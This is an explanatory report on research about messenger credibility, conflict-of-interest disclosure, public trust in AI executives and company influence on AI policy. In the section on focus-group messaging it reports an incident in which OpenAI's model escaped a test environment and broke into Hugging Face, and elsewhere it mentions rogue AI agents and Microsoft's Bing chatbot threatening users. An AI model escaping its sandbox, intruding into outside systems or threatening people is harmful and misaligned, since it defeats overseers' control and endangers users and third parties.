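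Herne and her co-authors had expected something like this, because a speaker who takes an unexpected side can confuse people. One of their examples is an animal rights activist who promotes fur production. Listeners may question the activist's motives before they admire the activist's honesty. An AI executive who calls for limits on AI could easily get the same reaction. The experiment doesn't refute Walster's, since rating an argument is different from changing one's mind, and the speaker's effect varied between arguments. But it is a good reason not to assume that admitting AI's dangers automatically earns trust.

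Insiders also differ from most neutral speakers in how much they know. In five experiments reported in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value used cars using the "blue book" price, the opinions of sources who had examined the car, or both. These sources varied in mechanical skill and could be friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. A source's bias had a larger effect when the source had more expertise. In the model that predicted this, listeners first adjust an estimate for the source's bias, then give it more weight if the source is an expert.

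A made-up example shows why this makes an expert's bias matter more. Suppose a car's book price is $5,000, and a friend of the seller values it at $6,000. The buyer lowers the friend's figure to $5,500 to allow for the friendship. If the friend is a good mechanic, the buyer might weigh that figure equally with the book price and settle on $5,250, which is $250 less than if the mechanic had been neutral. If the friend knows little about cars, and the buyer gives the friend's figure a quarter of the weight of the book price, the same $500 deduction lowers the buyer's final figure by only $100. By this logic, audiences should care more about a famous lab scientist's shares than about a junior official's, because they give the scientist's opinion more weight to begin with.

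### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse, although disclosure is the usual way to let listeners adjust for the conflict. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full.

The participants were 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Some, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others, the advisers, could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. The experimenters paid all estimators for accuracy. They paid one group of advisers for the estimators' accuracy too. They paid the remaining advisers more when estimators guessed too high, and told only some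 of the estimators about this incentive, in large bold type right under the advice.

The coins in a jar were worth $18.16 on average. The table shows the averages for each group.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
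| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict exaggerated by $3.32 relative to their private beliefs, compared with $7.10 among advisers who knew that the estimator had seen a warning about the conflict. Estimators who saw the warning moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, which had risen by $4.

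Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect listeners to discount their advice. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning, an effect called moral licensing. Both could happen on an AI advisory board. A member who has declared $10 million in shares may feel that the declaration has met their ethical obligation, and then argue harder for the company than before.

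The experiment is less conclusive than its fame suggests. Estimators earned less after disclosure, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). They also discounted the advice more, but that result was further from the threshold (p = 0.11). Participants tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were so scattered that the typical error grew. Cain tried to get around this by measuring errors against the private estimates of the unconflicted advisers instead of the real values. On that measure, the average error was $4.52 without disclosure and $6.20 with it.

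Cain, Loewenstein and Moore fixed several of these problems in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators got a photograph, a map and a page of facts about each house. They kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so an adviser could lose their trust. Conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write out the warning by hand. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict about $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate, but Cain reports that disclosure affected payoffs much as it had in the first experiment.

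People find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, which may be why estimators corrected too little. Cain and Moore gave 112 students quiz questions, such as the population of the United States, each with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, and told others that it was random. The suggestions strongly affected students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. An executive's published estimate of the chance of an AI disaster might influence people's own estimates in the same way, whether the executive benefits from a high or a low number.

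Later studies disagree about how often disclosure backfires. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested strategic exaggeration and moral licensing directly and found that both can lead advisers to give more biased advice. It also found that seeing biased and unbiased advice side by side helps listeners correct for the bias. That fits the idea of pairing a company researcher with a sceptic who has seen the same evidence.

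Other researchers have found that disclosure works better when advisers face feedback, penalties or professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that we can learn much about real life from the more positive experiments. In their view, disclosure works best in laboratories where participants can see, unrealistically clearly, that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors with industry ties mostly don't lie on purpose, and presumably most AI researchers don't either, so a listener who looks for signs of dishonesty may find none and conclude that the advice is sound.

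Government officials probably have an advantage over the students because they can punish an adviser who misleads them. But an official who accepts bad advice about a rare AI accident may wait years to find out, whereas the students learned what a jar was worth a few minutes after guessing. That feedback didn't noticeably help the students, though they received it in only three rounds.

### Company money and scientific evidence

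Insiders also bring test results, and audiences may judge those by who paid for them. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 specialists in internal medicine summaries of clinical trials of three invented drugs. They varied the quality of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding.

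The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they marked down company-funded trials whatever their quality and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. According to a summary from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they had the most confidence in trials funded by the NIH. If the public judges AI testing similarly, it will give too little credit to rigorous tests that companies pay for and too much to weak tests by government institutes.

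According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), though, these doctors had learned that the trials were imaginary and that the study was about funding disclosures. A doctor who knew this might well make a point of being sceptical. In two European experiments, the researchers hid their purpose from participants and got different results.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, sent each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials, all with favourable results. A third of the doctors saw no disclosure, a third saw the funder's name, and a third saw the funder's name and the authors' conflicts of interest. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence in the conclusions was only 0.4 points lower with full disclosure than with none, a gap that could easily be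 chance. The researchers designed the study to detect a large difference, so it can't rule out a moderate one. The true effect of full disclosure could plausibly be anything from a drop of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.4.

In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) had 395 Dutch psychiatrists rate a trial of a fictional antipsychotic drug. Disclosing company funding in the summary made practically no difference to the trial's credibility, which averaged 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it. Yet the same psychiatrists gave an average of 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results.

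The Dutch experiment also bears on whether speakers gain credibility by speaking against their interest. Half the psychiatrists read that the new drug was no better than an older one and had important side effects, which its maker would not want to publish. This version got a higher credibility rating than the favourable one, 5.10 points to 4.29. If the psychiatrists had been rewarding the company for its candour, the bad news should have gained extra credibility when the company funded the research, but it did not. They seem to have thought that good news about drugs is often exaggerated, whoever pays for the research.

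Psychiatrists who had recently seen a drug company representative rated the trial 0.63 points more credible than those who hadn't. This could be a small example of what Kwak calls cultural capture, or doctors who already trust the industry may be more willing to meet its salespeople.

### Scientists who take sides

Audiences might also penalize a researcher who has strong opinions about AI policy but no money at stake. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment on a similar question about climate scientists in the summer of 2014. Participants read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. One of the researchers describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, and The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* gives the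 sample size as 1,235 Americans.

Kotcher's team tested six kinds of advocacy, and five harmed neither Wilson's credibility nor that of other climate scientists, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. The exception was a post in favour of building more nuclear power plants, so readers may have been reacting to the policy itself rather than to a scientist promoting one. In a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

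A single Facebook post is also very little advocacy, and people might react differently to a scientist who has campaigned for years. Still, the result is encouraging for academics and for former AI company staff who have given up their shares and want to speak publicly about policy. It is much weaker evidence about serving executives, because Wilson didn't own a company that stood to profit from what he advocated.

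### Messages about AI

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains data from an experiment that directly tested AI companies as a source. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post described either a "visible" or an "invisible" AI risk, and came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or science influencers. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. They also rated their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post.

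Zhang's dataset comes with a codebook but no reported results, so we can't yet tell from it whether people believed the companies less than the scientists. Dividing 635 people among 12 versions of the post leaves about 53 for each. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a gap of more than about half a standard deviation, which is a large effect for changing the name on a post. Combining the two kinds of risk would lower the detectable gap to about 0.4 standard deviations. Companies also differ from scientists in fame and perceived expertise, so even a clear gap wouldn't prove that the companies' stake had caused it.

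American evidence comes from focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, held in July and August and reported in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants recorded their reactions by turning a dial up or down as they listened. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic AI risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't.

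For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now sounded real, and Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

The comparison isn't a controlled test of whether incidents make better messengers than executives, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Engagious also didn't randomly assign participants to the scripts, and the sessions took place weeks apart. It gives no sample sizes or scores, so readers can't judge whether the difference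 was bigger than chance alone would produce, and members of a focus group can influence one another.

The new script changed the kind of argument as well as the person making it. It replaced an opinion about the future with a description of a past event, which might have been more persuasive no matter who had held the opinion. To test whether having executives as messengers mattered, Engagious would have had to give participants the same warning from different people, or the same incident with and without an executive's comment.

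Engagious doesn't name a client. It was clearly looking for persuasive messages, since its main conclusion is that there is a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", and it found the rival, pro-AI script full of weak arguments. Those judgements may be right, but readers of a report about which messengers people trust would normally want to know who paid for it.

### Whether risk warnings are advertising

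A criminal obviously stands to lose from stronger law enforcement, but it is much harder to say whether the head of an AI company gains or loses by warning the public that AI could cause a catastrophe. Such warnings deserve some extra belief if they hurt the company, because the executive is then speaking against their own interest, but if they help it, the executive is just another self-interested speaker.

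There are good reasons to think these warnings hurt the companies that make them. A warning can frighten customers, encourage politicians to regulate, and, if an accident happens later, show a court that the company knew of the danger. Musk and Altman also both talked publicly about the dangers of advanced AI before they helped found OpenAI in December 2015, so they can't have started doing it to sell OpenAI's models.

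The advertising theory relies on the fact that AI's dangerous abilities, unusually, are often also its valuable ones. A drug company that warns of liver damage is describing something no patient wants, but an AI company that warns that its model is alarmingly good at finding security holes is describing an ability many customers would pay for. Investors may similarly infer that an industry whose technology could threaten civilisation could also be worth trillions of dollars. Warnings can also support rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. A warning can have all these effects even if it is accurate.

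Executives could also be sincere and still unreliable. Under the advertising theory, they have what Eagly and her co-authors called a reporting bias, but they may have a knowledge bias instead. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to start AI companies, and they then spend years telling investors how powerful it will become. They could easily end up overestimating both the benefits and the dangers. There is a faint hint of this sort of self-persuasion in the coin experiment, where advisers paid for high guesses also had slightly higher private estimates than the other advisers, although the difference may well have been chance. If AI executives persuade themselves in this way, evidence that they are sincere won't show whether they are right.

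The dispute is easier to settle for particular warnings than for warnings in general. A company that announces that its newest model has failed a safety test, and delays the launch, is clearly speaking against its own interest, because it loses money by doing so. This is less clear when a company says some future AI might be catastrophic while continuing to sell the current one, since it loses very little. It is also less clear when a company that charges for access to its models warns about the dangers of free downloadable ones, since the warning mostly hurts its competitors.

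An experiment could separate a warning's effect on public concern about a technology from its effect on demand for it. Researchers could attribute the same warning at random to a serving executive, a former employee without shares, an academic or nobody, and then measure how dangerous people think the technology is and how much they want to buy it or invest in it. If the executive's version raised demand for the product but not concern about it, that would support the advertising theory. About 400 people per version would be enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is well within the budget of an ordinary online survey.

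Executives' warnings may matter less to public support for safety rules than either side assumes. In the July sessions, Engagious found that participants supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Even the conservatives who were unmoved by Musk, Altman and Amodei were more receptive to specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation".

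## Surveys of public trust in AI company leaders

AI executives who join a safety initiative in the United States bring a mostly bad reputation with them. In several 2026 polls, about a third of Americans or fewer said they trusted the leaders of tech and AI companies.

### The latest figures

In November 2026, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, asked 1,754 American adults how much confidence they had in technology company leaders "to act in the best interests of the public", a question it regularly asks about various groups. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), published by the local news site FingerLakes1.com, reports that 4% had a great deal of confidence, 29% had a fair amount, 45% had little and 22% had none. The margin of error was 2.6 percentage points.

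The table compares tech leaders with other groups. The 2025 figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026), a survey of 5,111 adults. A dash means there is no published figure.

| Group | At least a fair amount of confidence, November 2026 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | – | 77% |
| The military | 75% | 76% |
| Police officers | 71% | 70% |
| Religious leaders | 56% | 56% |
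| Journalists | 52% | 47% |
| Business leaders | 38% | 36% |
| Technology company leaders | 33% | – |
| Elected officials | 32% | 28% |

*Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026), Pew's summary, describes confidence in tech leaders as lower than for the other groups. Elected officials scored a point lower, but a gap that small could easily be chance, so the two groups are effectively tied for last. The five-point gap between tech leaders and business leaders is probably real. Pew asked separate halves of its sample about these two groups, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points.

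Americans seem to think better of tech companies than of the people who run them. In June 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 17% for big business and 9% for Congress. In the other pollster's survey, however, tech leaders ranked below business leaders. The two pollsters used different questions, and "big business" is an unflattering phrase, but people could plausibly like tech products and still distrust the billionaires who sell them.

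AI leaders get lower ratings than tech leaders in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had "not so much", and 45% had none at all. That last figure is about twice the share who had no confidence in tech leaders in Pew's survey. The timing may have contributed to the gap, because Quinnipiac's poll followed news about rogue AI agents. The interview method probably didn't, because people tend to soften their opinions when they speak to a stranger. If Quinnipiac used live telephone interviewers in September, as it did in its May poll (2026), it should have got politer answers than Pew, whose respondents mostly answer online.

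Pollsters also mean different things by trust. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a daily question from 13 November, asks about the leaders of major AI companies but doesn't specify what they should be trustworthy about. A respondent who thought an executive was honest about a model's dangers but wouldn't put safety ahead of profit would have to give one answer for both. Pew asks whether people expect a group to serve the public, which is more relevant to a safety initiative.

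### Named executives

Governments appoint individuals, and the public trusts some more than others. CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine tech leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports that 35% trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, the highest share for any of the nine. Sam Altman of OpenAI got 31%, Elon Musk 30%, Mark Zuckerberg 29% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 24%. Alex Karp of the defence software company Palantir came last with 19%.

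Amodei did worse than Zuckerberg in the poll, but this doesn't establish that his warnings about AI have earned him nothing, because the poll may partly have measured fame. Internet Info Agency's *Over 70% of U.S. Youth Distrust Tech Giants, Wary of AI* (2026) reports a sample of 1,088 and distrust figures of 65% for Nadella and 81% for Karp. Each man's trust and distrust figures add up to exactly 100%, so the published results include no separate category for people who had never heard of him. Anyone who didn't recognise Amodei's name and answered "no" would have counted as distrusting him.

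The results may not hold for older people either. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) found that 79% of Americans aged 18 to 29 don't trust businesses to use AI, the highest share of any age group. *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) reported that 54% of adults of all ages had an unfavourable view of Musk and about two-thirds had an unfavourable view of Zuckerberg. But people can dislike Musk for his politics, or Zuckerberg for what Facebook did with their data, and still think that either man understands AI.

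### What changed since 2018

Americans once had more confidence in tech companies than in the federal government to manage AI. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults. Each respondent rated their confidence in five organisations, chosen at random from a list of 15, to manage the development and use of AI in the public's best interests. In the survey, 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in tech companies, compared with 26% for the federal government.

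The Partnership on AI, a coalition founded by tech companies, was also relatively well trusted. This suggests that company involvement doesn't automatically ruin a body's reputation, at least when the body is new. But few respondents knew much about it. The researchers had to supply a short description, and about one in five people answered "don't know" when asked about organisations of this kind.

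Even in 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that people trusted each big tech company less than they trusted "tech companies" as a category. People trusted Facebook least, by a wide margin. The survey took place shortly after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data, but a pilot survey a year earlier had found the same distrust of Facebook. An initiative that recruits "industry experts" may therefore poll well at first but lose support when it publishes their names.

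By 2026, tech leaders had no advantage over elected officials in Pew's survey. This doesn't prove that trust in the industry collapsed, because Zhang and Dafoe asked about companies managing AI, while Pew asked about leaders serving the public in general. Some recent polls still put companies ahead of the government. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) subtracted the share of people who distrust each organisation to use AI responsibly from the share who trust it. AI companies scored −14 and large tech companies −18, while the federal government scored lower than both. The safest conclusion is that Americans distrust both AI companies and the government, so staff at a government safety institute that hires from AI companies might be distrusted for their ties to each.

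### AI scientists

Scientists in general are far more popular than executives, but AI scientists are less popular than scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They used national samples of roughly 1,500 to 1,700 adults between 2023 and 2025. Respondents rated statements about each group from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

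In a February 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, not far below the 3.91 for scientists in general. The gap in trustworthiness was more than twice as large, with AI scientists scoring 2.97 and scientists in general 3.56. In the center's 2024 survey, 49% of Americans agreed that AI scientists were competent and 28% that they were trustworthy, compared with 70% and 59% for scientists in general. Only 15% thought that AI scientists shared their values.

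AI scientists' average rating of 2.97 is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so many of the people who didn't call them trustworthy must have been neutral. By contrast, 45% of Americans have no trust at all in AI company leaders. This suggests that a researcher who joins a safety institute is more likely to gain the public's trust than a chief executive is.

But the survey question referred to "AI scientists" without specifying their employer, so some respondents may have pictured a professor and others a Google engineer. We therefore can't use the survey to measure how much trust a researcher loses by working for a company, or regains by leaving one. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked separately about university researchers and tech companies. About 50% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and 44% had as much in tech companies,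 which is a surprisingly small difference.

AI scientists had the advantage that opinions of them weren't very political. In 2025, ideology explained 2% of the variation in people's overall view of AI scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general. Attitudes to AI itself have since shifted along party lines. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in which 56% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, the figures were almost the reverse, at 45% and 56%. If views of AI experts shift the same way, appointing one to a public safety initiative could reassure one party's voters and alarm the other's.

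AI experts also differ from the public in ways unrelated to who pays them. In a 2024 Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The members of a safety body that excluded everyone with company ties could therefore still be much more optimistic about AI than the public.

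### Independent bodies and government rules

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Mentioning slower development made the question harder to agree with than most questions about safety. But the word "independent" makes the standards sound good, and Quinnipiac didn't say who would write them. Respondents might have hesitated if they had been told how much testers depend on AI companies for access.

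People disagree more when they have to choose who should be in charge. In the CNBC poll, 40% of young adults wanted the federal government to set rules for AI and 36% preferred an independent expert body. Only 8% wanted no regulation. People can consistently distrust the government and still want it to regulate, since the alternative may be to leave the decisions to people they trust even less.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, gave authority to either the government or tech firms, and was either national or international. The researchers varied these features independently, which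 let them estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

Safety mattered most, with proposals that put it first 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first. Government authority had an advantage of only about three points over self-regulation by firms. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred the government, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated proposals one at a time. So people outside the companies' home countries don't necessarily object to industry having a large role, although choosing self-regulation over a weak state is little evidence of trust in AI company leaders such as Sam Altman.

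In the same survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trusting tech firms and wanting AI regulated. This result is only correlational, but it gives some evidence on a common worry that the goodwill insiders win for their companies will reduce public demand for regulation. It suggests that a company can become more popular without its admirers turning against regulation.

### Whether joining changes trust in the initiative

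None of these polls can show whether people would trust a safety initiative more or less if a particular executive joined it. A poll in which 24% of people trust Amodei doesn't imply that an institute would lose support by appointing him, because people may think the institute needs someone who understands the technology even if they wouldn't trust that person alone. They may also object to him as chair but not as one of 20 advisers. If his appointment won over as many people as it put off, average trust in the institute would not change.

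The closest evidence is about access to politicians. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of big tech companies, published a December 2025 poll of about 1,800 people on events that bring tech companies into contact with policymakers. In that poll, 42% said such events give companies undue influence, 35% said they let policymakers hear industry's concerns, and 22% weren't sure. Opinion looks harsher in Rainey Center's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, where voters said by 54% to 15% that tech executives should stay out of politics entirely. Most people may not consider safety testing politics, though, and neither poll compared opinions of an initiative with and without an executive involved.

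A better survey would describe the same AI safety body to everyone, with the same powers and budget, but randomly vary who belonged to it. One group would read nothing about the members. Without this group, the researchers couldn't tell whether an appointment raised or lowered trust. Other groups would read that the body included a serving chief executive, a former company researcher, a professor or a campaigner. Some versions would give a well-known name and others only the job, to separate the effect of Sam Altman from that of running an AI company. The researchers could also vary whether the person chaired the body or advised it, and whether they had sold their shares.

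Respondents would then rate the body's expertise and honesty separately, since an executive's presence might well raise one rating and lower the other. Half would also read that the body had found a new model safe, and half that it had found the model dangerous, and all would say whether they believed the verdict. An executive's presence might make a verdict of "safe" less believable and a verdict of "dangerous" more so, and a single question about trust would not reveal this.

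Such a survey would be large but feasible. Detecting a rise in trust from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 people per version, or 7,500 for five versions, which is roughly half of Lundgren and Tallberg's sample. Respondents would still be judging an imaginary institute. To see how a real appointment affects trust, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after it, and ask whether they had noticed it.

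## Interview and document studies of company influence on AI policy

Polls show that many Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, but they do not show whether those people influence policy in their own favour. Because most of the relevant conversations happen in private, researchers have interviewed people who watched the lobbying, and have read the testimony, articles and written comments it produced. Interviews can reveal methods that were never written down, while documents give exact words and dates, but mostly for arguments that companies were willing to make in public.

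### What policy experts have seen

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Ten were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, five with academics and other researchers, and two with a current and a former congressional staffer. The researchers didn't approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

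They defined regulatory capture as having two parts, a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. By this definition, a company that lobbies successfully for a good law hasn't captured anyone, and neither has one that benefits from a bad law that officials thought up by themselves. Each interviewee saw a table of ways in which companies might influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. The six most common answers were:

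| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which risks officials discuss and which remedies they consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials privately, at dinners or through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money, computing power and jobs affect what academics study |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold awkward facts and publicise flattering ones |
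| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives who are famous or technically expert |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor articles, co-host events and befriend journalists |

Agenda-setting is especially relevant to safety initiatives because it can look like ordinary technical help. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Others worried that lawmakers treat companies' published voluntary safety policies as the starting point for regulation. A company researcher on a safety body could unintentionally draw debate into technical details and make company policies the starting point for regulation.

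Most interviewees who worried about capture expected it to produce weak regulation or none. Only three talked about companies using AI rules against competitors, the kind of capture that most interested Stigler. One of them thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered in an industry where a single training run might cost a billion dollars. No interviewee suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought bank regulators had with banks. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was captured at the time, though many disliked how much influence companies had.

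The counts in the table show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it affected policy. The experts weren't a random sample, and a printed list of mechanisms probably reminded them of some they wouldn't have raised themselves. People at advocacy groups often oppose companies as part of their job, so they may see influence where a company lobbyist would see a good argument. Wei and his co-authors also deliberately left out influence that might benefit the public, so their study can't show whether insiders do more harm than good.

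Including company staff would help, but the employees who can talk to researchers may be the ones with the least to reveal. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025), a study of how different groups work together on rules for AI-generated media, drew on interviews with 23 people, seven of them from industry. Several others declined because of constraints from their employers.

Wei and colleagues proposed remedies for most of the channels. They wanted more technical expertise in government and civil society, so that officials would rely less on companies. They proposed independent funding for academics, think tanks and auditors. They suggested involving civil society before officials write the first draft of a law, because the draft frames what follows. They also recommended stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, and ethics offices that understand the AI industry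 well enough to spot conflicts of interest.

The interviewees were less hopeful. Most doubted that disclosure rules would do enough, and many thought little could be done about cultural capture. Technical expertise is also a complicated remedy. The former staffer said that more expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. That might be a subtle form of company influence, particularly if industry pays for the experts, or the experts may be recognising unworkable ideas.

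### Who writes about AI policy

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 news articles about four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", such as claims that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of laws on copyright, privacy, labour and competition.

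This is a useful catalogue of what journalists have reported, but the total is hard to interpret. Journalists write about scandals more readily than about meetings where nothing improper happened. A company that breaks copyright law may deserve punishment without having influenced a regulator, and an executive who says a rule would stifle innovation may be right.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. In October 2024 the authors added a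 note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they didn't name them.

The authors should have listed these ties, since future AI rules could affect all of the companies. It is less clear that the ties changed the article, because the other 12 authors put their names to the same argument. Casper and his co-authors picked the article as an example, so five in 17 isn't an estimate of how common undisclosed ties are in AI policy research. They cite earlier work which found that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for big tech companies or taken their money. If so, almost any technical paper on AI policy probably has authors with company ties, whether it favours or opposes regulation.

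A better test would be to collect every AI policy paper from a given period and have readers rate how strict the recommendations are without seeing the authors' names. If authors with company ties consistently recommended weaker rules, that would be a reason to worry. It still wouldn't show whether the ties or the views came first, because companies may prefer to hire and fund people who already agree with them. One of Wei's interviewees thought companies often do this.

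Casper and his co-authors have a more important objection to the 2024 article, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They argue that companies hold much of the evidence, so a government that waits for evidence before acting lets companies decide when it can act. For instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023, but Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and his co-authors therefore want governments to start with rules that make companies document and disclose more, then use what they learn to decide on stricter ones. This would also make safety bodies less dependent on what insiders are willing to share.

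### Safety research as an argument against regulation

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies can use safety work to hold off binding rules. It uses the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A company might avoid a privacy law by training its models on synthetic data, which arguably doesn't count as personal data. It might change future law by persuading officials that its own safety practices are enough.

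The second strategy relies on evaluations, the tests that AI safety institutes also run. Companies describe their evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, but describe the science of evaluation as too young to write into law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2024, in response to the California safety bill SB 1047, that this "nascency" was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that the science was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. According to Yew and Judge, the resulting research makes evaluations look more scientific, which makes the voluntary commitments look more adequate, and so the case for binding rules keeps weakening.

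A company can consistently hold both views, because a rough test may be good enough to make a developer cautious but not good enough to justify a fine. Yew and Judge don't claim that evaluations fail or that companies are insincere. But "too early" has no obvious end, so officials who hear this argument should ask what a test would have to achieve before its maker would accept a law that relied on it.

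Yew and Judge show how the companies' argument could influence policy more clearly than they show that it has. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", which resembled the companies' argument. But several members of Congress had made a similar case to him in an open letter, and some academics with no obvious stake were also cautious. Newsom could have got the idea from the companies, from one of these other sources, or on his own.

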